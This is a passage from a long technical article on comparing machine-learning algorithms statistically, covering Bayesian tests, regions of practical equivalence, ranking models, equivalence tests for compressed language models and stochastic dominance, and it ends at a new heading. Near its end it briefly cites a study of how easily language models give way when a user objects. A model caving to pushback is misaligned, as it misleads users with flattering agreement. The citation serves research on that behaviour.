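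For nbc and aode, the test gives a 90% probability that aode is practically better and a 10% probability that the two are equivalent. The test averages pairs of differences, and the 90% means that aode had the largest share of these averages in 90% of the draws. It is not the chance that aode will be practically better on a new data set. Among the 54 published mean differences, aode was ahead by more than one point on 24 data sets and nbc on three, and the other 27 differences lay inside the region. The test still favours aode because one large loss for nbc pulls many pair averages out of the region. With equal weights, 58% of the pair averages lie on aode's side, 39% inside the region and 3% on nbc's side.

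Benavoli and colleagues also describe a Bayesian sign test, which counts single differences instead of pairs. On the same 54 differences, with the same prior, it gives equivalence a probability of about 69%. Both calculations are valid, but they define the typical difference differently, and the choice between them changes which verdict is more likely.

The test can also give a very high probability from very little data, because it assumes that any future difference will resemble one already observed. If A wins by 3 points on each of only two data sets, the test gives a 96% probability that A is practically better. The ordinary signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.5 for the same results.

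### The hierarchical model

Both versions of the signed-rank test ignore how precisely the experiment measured each difference. The third test, a hierarchical model, corrects this. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, set it out in detail. It has two levels:

- On each data set, the cross-validation differences vary around that data set's true mean difference, with their own standard deviation and the usual correlation.
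- The true mean differences vary from one data set to another according to a Student distribution, whose centre, spread and shape the model estimates. A Student distribution can have heavy tails, so a few unusual data sets don't distort the rest.

The model estimates everything together, so each data set's estimate draws on all the others. This is called shrinkage. In a simplified version with normal distributions, the estimate for one data set is

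w × (its observed difference) + (1 − w) × (the average over all data sets)

where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²), σ₀ is the standard deviation of the true differences between data sets and σₙ is the standard error on this one. Suppose the average is −2 points and σ₀ is 3 points. An observed difference of −6 points shrinks to −5.6 if its standard error is 1 point, and to −2.8 if its standard error is 6.

Corani and colleagues proved that shrinkage lowers the mean squared error by the factor w, even though cross-validation results are correlated. In a simulation, the typical error of the ordinary estimate was about 1.9 points. Shrinkage reduced it to about 1.3 points with five data sets and 1.1 points with 50. Shrinkage also partly answers the objection to the flat prior, because the other data sets show how much these two algorithms usually differ.

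The model draws 4,000 plausible versions of the distribution over data sets. For each, it calculates the probability that the difference on the next data set will fall below, inside or above the region, and records which of the three is most probable. As in the signed-rank version, each reported figure is the share of draws in which that outcome was the most probable. The analysis of 54 data sets took about three minutes.

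### Results over 54 data sets

The table compares the ordinary signed-rank test with the two Bayesian tests for five pairs of classifiers. Hidden naive Bayes (hnb) is another method that relaxes the independence assumption of nbc. The three percentages are the probabilities that the first classifier is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the second is practically better.

| Pair | Signed-rank p-value | Bayesian signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
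|---|---|---|---|
| nbc, aode | about 10⁻⁶ | 0 / 10 / 90 | 0 / 28 / 72 |
| aode, hnb | 0.654 | 0 / 96 / 4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| j48, j48gr | below 0.001 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| nbc, j48 | 0.463 | 23 / 0 / 77 | 20 / 1 / 79 |
| aode, j48 | 0.077 | 91 / 3 / 6 | 46 / 51 / 3 |

The significance test gave large p-values for both aode versus hnb and nbc versus j48, so it could not distinguish the two cases. The Bayesian tests found aode and hnb practically equivalent. They gave no decision for nbc and j48, but assigned almost no probability to equivalence. These two classifiers seem to differ on many data sets without either being consistently ahead.

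For j48 and j48gr, the significance test and the Bayesian tests lead to different conclusions. The modified tree, j48gr, was more accurate on most data sets, so the signed-rank test rejected the hypothesis of equal performance, but the gains were tiny. Under the Bayesian model, the two classifiers were practically equivalent, and this result held when Corani and colleagues halved the region of practical equivalence to plus or minus half a percentage point.

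The two Bayesian tests disagree about aode and j48. Benavoli and colleagues attribute large disagreements like this to noise in the cross-validation results. They prefer the hierarchical model because only it accounts for that noise. They write that this model finds aode better than nbc in almost 100% of cases, but their table gives 72%.

Two algorithms can be judged equivalent over many data sets and still show practical differences on some of them. The hierarchical model reported with certainty that aode and hnb were equivalent, yet the single-data-set test found a practical difference on 6 of the 54 data sets. In the extreme case, suppose the difference on the next data set had a 34% chance of falling inside the region of practical equivalence and a 33% chance of falling on each side of it. With enough data sets, the model's probability of equivalence would approach 1, although about two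 data sets in three would show a practical difference.

### How often are the verdicts right?

Nobody knows the true differences on real data sets, so Corani and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on simulated classifiers, with 500 repetitions for each setting. When the median difference was exactly zero and most data sets fell inside the region of practical equivalence, the signed-rank test rejected about 5% of the time, as it should. With 50 data sets, the model declared equivalence in about 70% of repetitions. When the true median difference was half a point, again with 50 data sets, the signed-rank test rejected in about 25% of repetitions and the model declared equivalence in about 40%. The model never declared a practical difference in either setting.

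When the true difference was 1.5 points, just outside the region, the signed-rank test detected it more often than the model did. The two had similar power for differences above 2 points. The model had lower power near the region because its verdict, by definition, requires evidence that a difference exceeds one point, while the signed-rank test requires only evidence that it isn't zero.

These simulations favoured the model because the true differences came from a Cauchy distribution, one of the Student distributions the model assumes. Corani and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on artificial classification problems, comparing a decision tree with linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a straight boundary. Linear discriminant analysis was better by more than one point in 65% of the settings. The model detected this in 27.5% of 200 repetitions and the signed-rank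 test in 28%.

In a further 44% of repetitions, the model gave the right answer a probability below 95% but at least three times that of each alternative. In 2%, it wrongly favoured equivalence by that margin. The undecided results were therefore informative, although a researcher who acts on odds of 3 to 1 will make more errors than one who waits for 95%.

### Sensitivity to the prior

Benavoli and colleagues checked how much the prior affects the signed-rank version by moving the invented observation from zero to plus or minus infinity. The probability that aode is practically better than nbc stayed between 89% and 90%. The probability that aode and hnb are equivalent ranged from 95.0% to 96.1%, and the probability that hnb is practically better than j48gr ranged from 94.4% to 96.1%. The choice of prior can therefore change a verdict when the probability is close to the threshold. The prior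 has little influence here because the invented observation has an average weight of 0.9% with 54 data sets, compared with 9% with five.

The hierarchical model's conclusions depend somewhat on the prior for the shape of the Student distribution, for which earlier researchers had proposed two versions. With one of these, the probability that hnb was practically better than j48 was 95%. Corani and colleagues recommend a more flexible prior, which gave 87%, because it fits the data better and makes the results more stable. Changing the upper limits of the priors on the standard deviations tenfold made no difference.

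### Who sets the width of the region?

The analyst chooses the width of the region of practical equivalence. Corani and colleagues call one point a sensible default and add that no limits are uniquely correct. They justify having a region with Hand's 2006 point that other uncertainties, such as a change in the population after deployment, can outweigh a small gain measured in an experiment. Hand's argument does not determine how wide the region should be.

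The width of the region of practical equivalence can matter more than the prior. The table shows the posterior probabilities for three data sets when the region is half or twice as wide, calculated from the published results for nbc and aode.

| Region | anneal: aode practically better | anneal: equivalent | audiology: equivalent | breast-cancer: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 99.5% | 0.5% | 60% | 38% |
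| ±1 point | 95% | 5% | 91% | 68% |
| ±2 points | 46% | 54% | 99.9% | 95% |

A researcher who chose the width after seeing the results could get almost any verdict on anneal. Corani and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure of the limits to report results for several widths.

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, criticises the one-point default because Benavoli and colleagues did not justify it. A gain of one point is probably unimportant for a classifier that is 79% accurate, but impressive for one at 98%, where it halves the errors. Wainer had earlier derived such limits from evidence, in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) and in later work with Cawley. The first limit was close to one point and the second was half of that. Wainer knew of no proposed limit for other common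 measures of a classifier's quality.

Optimisers' results have no natural scale on which to base a default region of practical equivalence. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020), a review of how researchers compare optimisers, applied the Bayesian signed-rank test to results whose differences ranged from 0 to 15,000. It set the region at plus or minus 10, which is 0.07% of the range, whereas the default for accuracy is 1% of the range. Even with that narrow region, the test did not rule out equivalence, although the ordinary signed-rank test had rejected equality. A region of plus or minus 150, or 1% of the range, would have made equivalence more probable.

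### A region for the probability of winning

Wainer solves this by defining the region in terms of the probability that one algorithm beats the other on a data set, a scale that is the same for every measure. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons, gives each algorithm a strength w. The probability that A beats B is w_A/(w_A + w_B), so an algorithm with twice the strength of another beats it two times in three. The Bayesian version estimates the strengths of all the algorithms together from a table of wins and losses. Wainer calls two algorithms equivalent if the probability that one beats the other lies between 45% and 55%, and admits that these limits are somewhat arbitrary too.

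The two kinds of region can give very different answers for the same scores. Wainer compared XGBoost and LightGBM, two similar methods that combine many decision trees, on 20 data sets. Their accuracies never differed by more than 1.5 points. The Bayesian signed-rank test gave a probability of practically 100% that they were equivalent. The Bradley–Terry model gave 49%, because a record of nine wins, eight losses and three ties is too short to show that the probability of winning is close to one half. Even a pair with a perfectly even record would need about 380 data sets to reach 95% if analysed alone. In Wainer's largest experiment, with 16 classifiers on 132 data sets, the model classified eight of the 120 pairs as equivalent. It needed fewer data sets there because it also used each classifier's results against the others.

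Counting wins discards the size of the differences. LightGBM scored 52.5% to XGBoost's 52.4% on one data set, which counts as a win, although each was ahead on two of the four test folds. Wainer therefore adds a second rule that counts a result as a tie if the difference is less than 0.4 standard deviations of the scores across folds.

Across ten random selections of five classifiers and 20 data sets, which gave 100 pairs of classifiers in total, the model found 40 differences that Demšar's procedure missed, and it missed none that the procedure found. Wainer concludes that the model is stronger, but it also applies a looser standard. A 95% posterior probability for one direction corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.10 with no correction for the number of pairs, while Demšar's procedure limits the chance of any false positive among all the pairs to 5%. Real data can't show how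 many of the extra differences were genuine.

Wainer also tested whether the model predicts results on new data sets. Its 90% intervals for the probability of winning contained only 32% to 44% of the win rates on new data, and Wainer concludes that the model is overconfident. Part of the shortfall arises because the test used only ten new data sets for each selection. If two algorithms are exactly even, the win rate on ten data sets lies between 40% and 60% only about 66% of the time, so even an accurate interval for the true probability would often miss the observed rate. The shortfall was smaller in a simpler check, which used the pairs where the model gave one algorithm at least a 90% probability of being better. The model predicted that this algorithm would win more of the new data sets in about 75 cases, and it did in 64.

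### Rankings of optimisers

Researchers who compare optimisers usually have more than two and want to know which is best. *Bayesian Inference for Algorithm Ranking Analysis* (Calvo, Ceberio and Lozano, 2018) proposes estimating the probability that each optimiser is the best. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to complete rankings. Each algorithm has a weight equal to its probability of ranking first, and the weights add up to 1. Each later place goes to one of the remaining algorithms, with probability proportional to its weight. If three optimisers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that they finish in that order is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3.

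*Bayesian Performance Analysis for Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking* (Calvo, Shir and colleagues, 2019) applied the model to 11 optimisers on 23 problems, each in four sizes, with 11 runs for every combination. On one of the largest problems, a random local search, which changes one randomly chosen bit at a time, had an estimated 43% probability of being the fastest to reach the target. The 90% interval ran from 27% to 59%, so 11 runs left a lot of uncertainty. Even with so few runs, a prior that favoured the worst optimisers gave almost the same result as one that favoured the best.

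The model can also describe how the answer changes with the budget, the number of solutions an optimiser may try. On one problem, a greedy hill climber was clearly the most likely to be best at small budgets but lost its lead as the budget grew. For a group of harder problems, the intervals were narrow and the probabilities were similar for all 11 optimisers. Calvo and colleagues attribute the similar probabilities to equivalent performance rather than a lack of data. A non-significant result could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

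The estimate for a pair of algorithms depends on which others are in the study. *Bayesian analysis of algorithm rankings*, a guide to the software for the model, gives an example with eight algorithms. The model's estimate of how often FrogCOL beats FruitFly is far from the observed share of wins because a third algorithm, Ikeda, never beats FrogCOL but beats FruitFly in 10% of cases, which lowers FruitFly's weight. Demšar's procedure for several algorithms has a similar weakness. Wainer found a related effect in the Bradley–Terry model, whose conclusions about the same three classifiers became more certain when the analysis included 13 others.

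Other researchers have extended these models. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the effect of each benchmark problem. In *Bayesian Performance Analysis for Algorithm Ranking Comparison*, Rojas-Delgado, Ceberio and colleagues estimate other quantities, such as the probability that two algorithms hold the same relative position in the ranking. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) uses both the Plackett–Luce and the Bradley–Terry models from this work to compare algorithms that can return a solution whenever they are stopped.

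Ranking models avoid having to choose a region in the units of the problem, but they discard the size of the differences between algorithms, which such a region needs. Calvo and colleagues warn that their model does not measure how far the best algorithm is ahead of the next. An optimiser 1% faster than its rivals in every run would have the same probability of ranking first as one ten times faster.

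## How can two algorithms be shown to perform equally well?

Researchers can use the Bayesian tests of Benavoli and colleagues to conclude that two classifiers perform equally well because they first choose a margin below which differences are too small to matter. An equivalence test is a significance test that also uses a margin, such as one percentage point. Its null hypothesis is that the two algorithms differ by at least that much, so rejecting it shows that the true difference is smaller.

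An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis, so a non-significant result means only that the test has not shown equivalence. A researcher with too few runs can no longer report it as equal performance. A false positive means declaring two algorithms equivalent when they differ by the margin or more, and the 0.05 threshold limits how often this happens. The margin has to be larger than zero because no experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero. Pharmacologists developed these tests to check that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amounts as the original.

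### The two one-sided tests

Let d be the observed difference between two mean scores, SE its standard error and δ the margin. The null hypothesis has two parts, because the true difference could be δ or more in either direction. The standard procedure, known as TOST (two one-sided tests), tests each part separately with an ordinary t-statistic:

t₁ = (d + δ) / SE  and  t₂ = (d − δ) / SE

A large positive t₁ rejects the hypothesis that the true difference is −δ or lower, and a large negative t₂ rejects the hypothesis that it is δ or higher. The researcher declares equivalence only if both tests reject at 0.05, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the true difference is δ or higher, a false declaration requires the second test to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the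 first test if the true difference is −δ or lower.

An equivalent rule uses a confidence interval. With a large sample, the first test rejects when d − 1.645 × SE is above −δ, and the second rejects when d + 1.645 × SE is below δ. Both therefore reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts 5% in one tail.

The equivalence test distinguishes between the two data sets in the earlier example, which had the same p-value of about 0.62. The difference was 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.2 on the first, and 2 points with a standard error of 4 on the second. The 90% intervals run from −0.2 to 0.4 and from −4.6 to 8.6. With a margin of one point, the test declares equivalence only on the first data set.

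### How many runs does equivalence take?

Suppose the true difference is zero and each algorithm has n runs whose scores have standard deviation s, so that SE = s√(2/n). The test declares equivalence when d lies within δ − 1.645 × SE of zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, d may fall outside that range 10% of the time on each side, and a normal variable exceeds 1.282 standard errors 10% of the time. The margin must therefore be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors wide, which gives

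n = 2 × (2.93 × s/δ)²

The formula for showing equivalence uses 2.93 where the formula for detecting a difference uses 2.80. Showing that two optimisers are equivalent to within 0.2σ therefore takes about 430 runs of each, compared with 390 to detect a difference of 0.2σ. With 20 runs of each, the equivalence test reaches 80% power only if the margin is at least about 0.93σ.

These figures are a best case because they assume that the algorithms perform exactly equally. If the true difference is closer to one end of the margin, the interval has less room on that side, and the number of runs needed grows without limit as the difference approaches δ.

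### Two runs of each method

Knopov and Shvai worked out this formula for machine-learning experiments after Knopov had tried to show that two methods of training joint energy-based models were equivalent. These models are image classifiers that also learn what typical images look like, so they can flag unfamiliar ones. The methods differed in how they generated sample images during training. The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

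Knopov trained each method twice and averaged the AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images. The established method scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the new one scored 0.7003 and 0.7155. The means differ by 0.0056, which is within the margin of 0.01. But the standard error is 0.0080, so t₁ is about 1.95 and t₂ about −0.55. With only two runs of each method, the t-distribution has barely more than one degree of freedom, and the p-values are about 0.13 and 0.33. The test therefore does not establish equivalence. The 90% interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the equivalence range of −0.01 to 0.01.

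The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. With a standard deviation of 0.008 and two runs per method, the interval extends about 0.023 on either side of the observed difference, so it could not fit inside a margin of 0.01 even if that difference were zero. The methods could have passed the test only if runs of the same method happened to agree unusually well. In simulations that Knopov and Shvai matched to these four runs, exactly equal methods passed 2.6% of the time.

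The formula gives the number of runs that would have been enough:

n = 2 × (2.93 × 0.008/0.01)² ≈ 11

This calculation treats the standard deviation as known. Using the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution raises the required number of runs per method to 12, which gave 81% power in the simulations. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42. Halving the margin to 0.005 would raise the requirement to 45 runs, even if the two methods performed exactly equally well.

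The estimate of 12 is rough because it rests on a standard deviation calculated from four runs. Knopov and Shvai put the plausible range at 4 to several thousand runs. They also point out that equivalence on average would not have meant equivalence on each set of images. The new method was ahead by 0.028 on one of the five sets and behind by 0.012 on another, and both differences were larger than the margin.

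### Testing the formula on a thousand networks

Real scores are not normally distributed, so Knopov and Shvai also checked the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their random seed. The typical network classified about 49% of images correctly, and the standard deviation across networks was 1.36 points, but a minority did much worse. The formula requires 33 runs of each method for a margin of one point. Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two groups of 33 networks from the collection, so the true difference was zero, and the test declared equivalence 80% of the time. When they shifted one group's scores by exactly the margin, the test never falsely declared equivalence more than 5.5% of the time.

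A researcher normally has to estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot, which works less well. When the formula used a pilot of five runs of each method to set the number of fresh runs, the test declared equivalence only 60% of the time. Small pilots usually underestimate the standard deviation, and here most of them missed the rare bad networks. Using the upper end of an 80% confidence bound for the variance raised the rate to 78%, but it also raised the typical number of runs from 24 to 39.

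Rare failures can also lead a test to declare two algorithms equivalent when they aren't. Suppose two algorithms are identical except that 5% of one's runs collapse and lose 30 points. Their true means differ by 1.5 points, but five runs of the failing algorithm will include no collapse 77% of the time. In those cases, if ordinary runs vary little, the test will declare the algorithms equivalent within one point. Knopov and Shvai advise inspecting the individual scores first, and add that a short pilot without failures can't rule them out.

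### Compressed language models

Claims of equal performance are especially common for compressed language models, which store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often call a compressed model "near-lossless" because its benchmark score is within a fraction of a point of the original's. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined how much evidence such scores provide.

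Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records. Each compares a compressed model with its original on one task and includes the result for every question. The median gap in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions that only one model answered correctly was 12%. The gap is small because most of the changes cancel out. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression made 34 of 198 answers wrong and corrected another 34.

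These changes matter for the test because they determine its standard error. On each question the difference between the two models is −1, 0 or 1. If the models are equally accurate overall, its variance is simply the disagreement rate q, the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. The number of questions needed for a margin m is therefore

n = q × (2.93/m)²

The number of questions needed rises with the disagreement rate, and the formula has no term for the benchmark's difficulty. In Singh's records, the median disagreement was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14% on the broader and easier MMLU. Showing equivalence on MMLU therefore takes almost three times as many questions as on GPQA.

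Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a measured result rather than a standard chosen beforehand. None of the sources released the answers to individual questions on the tasks in its claim, so nobody else could run the test. Singh doesn't argue that any of the claims is false.

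### Checking Singh's sample sizes

One of Singh's experiments compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The scores differed by 0.58 points, and the models disagreed on 17.66% of the problems. Singh calculated that it would take 2,730 problems to show equivalence within two points with 80% power.

That number is too low. Singh's formula adds 1.645 and 0.842, where the formula above adds 1.645 and 1.282. The value 0.842 is right for a single one-sided test, because a normal variable exceeds it 20% of the time. But when the true difference is zero, both tests are equally likely to fail:

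1. With 2,730 problems, the standard error is √(0.1766/2,730), or 0.80 points, so the margin of two points is 2.49 standard errors.
2. The test declares equivalence if the observed difference is within 2.49 − 1.645 = 0.84 standard errors of zero.
3. The observed difference is above that range 20% of the time and below it 20% of the time, so the power is 60%.

For 80% power, each failure may happen only 10% of the time, so n = 0.1766 × (2.93/0.02)², or about 3,780 problems. *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions* (2018) makes the same adjustment for equivalence trials with a symmetric margin. All of Singh's required sample sizes need to be about 39% larger.

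| Benchmark | Median disagreement | Questions for ±2 points, Singh | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The correction strengthens Singh's point about the GSM8K experiment. Two models that disagree this often have a standard error of 1.33 points on 1,000 problems, so the 90% interval extends 2.19 points either way and can't fit inside a two-point margin whatever the models score. Running each model once on all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set would not be enough either. Singh averaged five versions of each compressed model, which narrows the interval somewhat, and reports a 95% interval from −2.24 to 1.34 points. The 90% interval would end very close to −2, and Singh draws no conclusion.

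The correction changes the audit's results only slightly. Eleven of the 16 claims gave enough information to estimate the number of questions needed for a two-point margin, and Singh found that ten had used enough. Those ten still pass, because their evaluations were large enough to detect differences of half the margin or less. The eleventh came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions. Singh considered it borderline because the requirement ranged from 1,364 to 4,328 depending on the assumed disagreement. The corrected lower figure is about 1,890, so the paper falls slightly short even at the low end of the range.

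### Choosing a margin

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. Knopov's new training method was harder to implement than the established one, and Knopov judged that a gain of less than 0.01 in AUROC would not justify the extra work. A loss of more than 0.01 would have ruled the method out as a replacement. This reasoning depends on what the algorithms are for, so it can't give a standard margin for every comparison, and it is open to dispute. Knopov also chose 0.01 only when analysing the results, which Knopov and Shvai acknowledge is not how the procedure should work.

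A researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, as with the width of a region of practical equivalence. The choice of margin mattered in Singh's audit, where the number of claims with too few questions rose from one to five when Singh used each source's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh later withdrew that analysis because the sources had reported these differences as results, not adopted them as tolerances.

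Researchers sometimes define the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation in their own data. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, reject this because a null hypothesis can't depend on the observed data. This definition also favors noisy experiments, since the margin widens as scores vary more. A margin in the original units, such as accuracy points, avoids the problem.

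The number of available runs limits how small the margin can be, because halving the margin quadruples the runs needed. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from a different seed. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, with only 277 test examples, the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Showing equivalence within one point would take 636 runs of each method, and showing it within five points would still take 27. When the purpose of the comparison doesn't determine a margin, one fallback is the smallest difference that the available runs could detect. That margin reflects the limits of the experiment and may be far larger than a user would tolerate.

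Researchers who did not choose a margin in advance can still report an upper bound on the size of the true difference. The end of the 90% interval further from zero is a 95% upper bound. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 points, they can report that the difference is below 0.4 points and let readers decide whether that is negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a bound of this kind from an experiment that asked language models whether someone had altered their internal computation. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points, which is a narrow enough margin for almost any purpose.

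A researcher may need to rule out a difference in only one direction. Someone choosing a cheaper compressed model wants to know that it is not much worse than the original, and would welcome an improvement. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which is one of the two one-sided tests. Singh's formula is correct for this purpose, so 2,730 problems would give 80% power to show that one model is less than two points worse than the other.

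### When the data show neither a difference nor equivalence

A researcher can run the ordinary test and the equivalence test on the same data, and neither result determines the other. The table gives five comparisons by Knopov and Shvai, in percentage points of accuracy, with an equivalence margin of one point. The first compares two optimisers on the small image classifiers, and the others compare training settings for BERT on three language tasks.

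| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and SGD, images, 10 pairs | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | no | yes |
| Two learning rates, MNLI, 25 pairs | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | yes | yes |
| Two learning rates, SST-2, 25 pairs | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | yes | no |
| Two learning rates, RTE, 25 pairs | 9.8 | 7.4 to 12.3 | yes | no |
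| Shorter and longer training, RTE, 5 pairs | 4.0 | −1.3 to 9.4 | no | no |

On MNLI the two learning rates give different accuracies, but the difference is too small to matter. An ordinary test can't show both that a difference exists and that it is negligible. On RTE the whole interval for the difference lies outside the margin, so the accuracies differ by more than one point. On SST-2 there is a difference, but it could be slightly above or below one point.

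The last row is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of nine points. A failed equivalence test doesn't prove a difference, just as a non-significant result doesn't prove equality. *REACT to NHST* (2023) recommends giving one of three verdicts, according to whether the interval lies inside the margin, outside it, or across its edge. The usual equivalence test fails in both of the last two cases, so a reader told only that it failed can't distinguish the result for the two learning rates on RTE from the result for training lengths.

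Inconclusive results are very common. In Singh's older group of 1,398 comparisons, mostly of compressed models made by volunteers, 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points. The share was 78% in a newer group of 309 comparisons from a single company, although the compression was much gentler. Many of these comparisons used only a few hundred questions.

The remedy is more data, and the formula gives the amount. If more runs are impractical, the researcher can report the interval and leave the question open. Adding a few runs at a time and retesting until the interval fits within the margin raises the rate of false declarations of equivalence, just as repeated testing raises the error rate of an ordinary test. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend using pilot runs only to plan the experiment and excluding them from the final test. In *Are You Sure You're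 Sure?*, a study of how easily language models give way when a user objects, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) report no effect only when an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance, or a Bayes factor, supports that conclusion.

### How the verdicts compare with the Bayesian ones

With a flat prior, an equivalence test and a region of practical equivalence use nearly the same numbers, and their conclusions differ only because they allow different amounts of the distribution to lie outside the margin. Kruschke's rule in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* requires the 95% posterior interval to lie inside the region, while Benavoli and colleagues require 95% of the posterior probability to lie inside it. The table shows how many standard errors the observed difference must be from the nearer end of the margin.

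| Rule | Observed difference at zero | Observed difference close to one end |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence test (90% interval inside) | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Benavoli and colleagues (95% of the probability inside) | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| Kruschke (95% interval inside) | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The equivalence test is therefore the easiest to pass. The comparison of nbc and aode on the audiology data set fails all three rules. The probability of practical equivalence was 91%, and about 8 of the remaining 9 percentage points lie on one side of the equivalence region, so the p-value of the equivalence test is about 0.08.

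Lakens (2017) compared the sample sizes needed for Kruschke's rule and the equivalence test. With 100 observations per group and a margin of half a standard deviation, simulations gave Kruschke's rule a power of about 88%. An equivalence test at a threshold of 0.025, which uses the same 95% interval, also needs 100 observations per group for this power. At the usual threshold of 0.05, its power would be about 94%. Lakens concludes that the two approaches will mostly lead to very similar inferences, and that the main advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it can use prior information.

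In *Decisions about equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023) simulated the equivalence test, Kruschke's rule and a Bayes factor that compares differences inside the margin with differences outside it. They recommended the Bayes factor over the other two. In a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, they report that the equivalence test and Kruschke's rule generally needed more than 250 observations in each group to be useful, even with margins of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and practically never declared equivalence in smaller samples. The Bayes factor declared equivalence more often, but it also made more false declarations.

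Campbell and Gustafson repeated the simulation, but first adjusted each method so that it would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time. The Bayes factor and Kruschke's rule then had almost identical power, whatever the width of the prior. Their power also matched that of a version of the equivalence test that is more powerful than the two one-sided tests in small samples. To meet the 5% limit, the Bayes factor needed a threshold between 4.0 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. The common threshold of 3 was too lenient in every setting, and much of the Bayes factor's apparent advantage came from a higher rate of wrongly declaring equivalence.

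Knopov's two runs of each method would still have been too few for the more powerful version of the test. Even if the standard error were known to be 0.008, the test would show equivalence only about 11% of the time when the methods were exactly equal.

Linde and colleagues, in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, replied that the adjusted results have little bearing on practice because researchers use the methods with their customary thresholds. Researchers do work this way, which makes the customary thresholds more important to readers. A Bayes factor of 3 and a p-value of 0.05 can both lead to a report of "equivalence" within the same margin, but the Bayes factor report will be wrong more often when the true difference is at the edge of that margin.

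## What does comparing whole distributions add?

Equivalence tests, like most of the methods described so far, compare the average scores of two algorithms. But two algorithms can have almost the same average and behave very differently from run to run, in which case the better choice depends on what the user needs.

Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance*, illustrate this with invented data. Suppose the scores are the error rates of neural networks trained with two optimisers, A and B, so lower is better. A's average error is 2.05% and B's is 2.00%. A's error is usually about 2.1%, but in 7.5% of its runs it is about 1.0%. B's error is close to 1.9% in 97.5% of its runs and about 6.9% in the rest.

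B has the better average and usually wins when one run of each is compared. But someone building a system to detect breast cancer might prefer A, because it never produces an error of 6.9%. Someone who can train ten networks and keep the best should also prefer A, because ten runs of A have a 54% chance of including one with an error of about 1.0%, and B almost never gets that low.

Comparing medians instead of averages does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, A's scores cluster around 0.05 and 0.07 and B's around 0.06 and 0.08. A looks better, and its average is lower, at 0.060 against 0.070 for B. But B has the lower median, because 51.1% of B's runs fall in its lower cluster and only 48.9% of A's do. This puts B's median in its lower cluster, at about 0.0625, and A's in its upper cluster, at about 0.0675.

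### Better at every threshold

An algorithm's cumulative distribution, G(x), is the probability that a run scores x or lower. If lower scores are better, a higher curve is better. Algorithm A stochastically dominates algorithm B if G_A(x) is at least as high as G_B(x) at every threshold x, and higher at some threshold.

Dominance matters because it settles the choice for everyone. If A dominates B, A has at least as high an expected value as B however a user values the scores, provided that the user never prefers a worse score to a better one (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*). The cancer researcher and the person who keeps the best of ten networks would then choose the same algorithm.

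If the curves cross, neither algorithm dominates. In the two-optimiser example, A is more likely than B to have an error below 1.5% or below 5%, but B is more likely to have one below 2%. The better choice therefore depends on how much error a user can tolerate.

### The probability that A beats B

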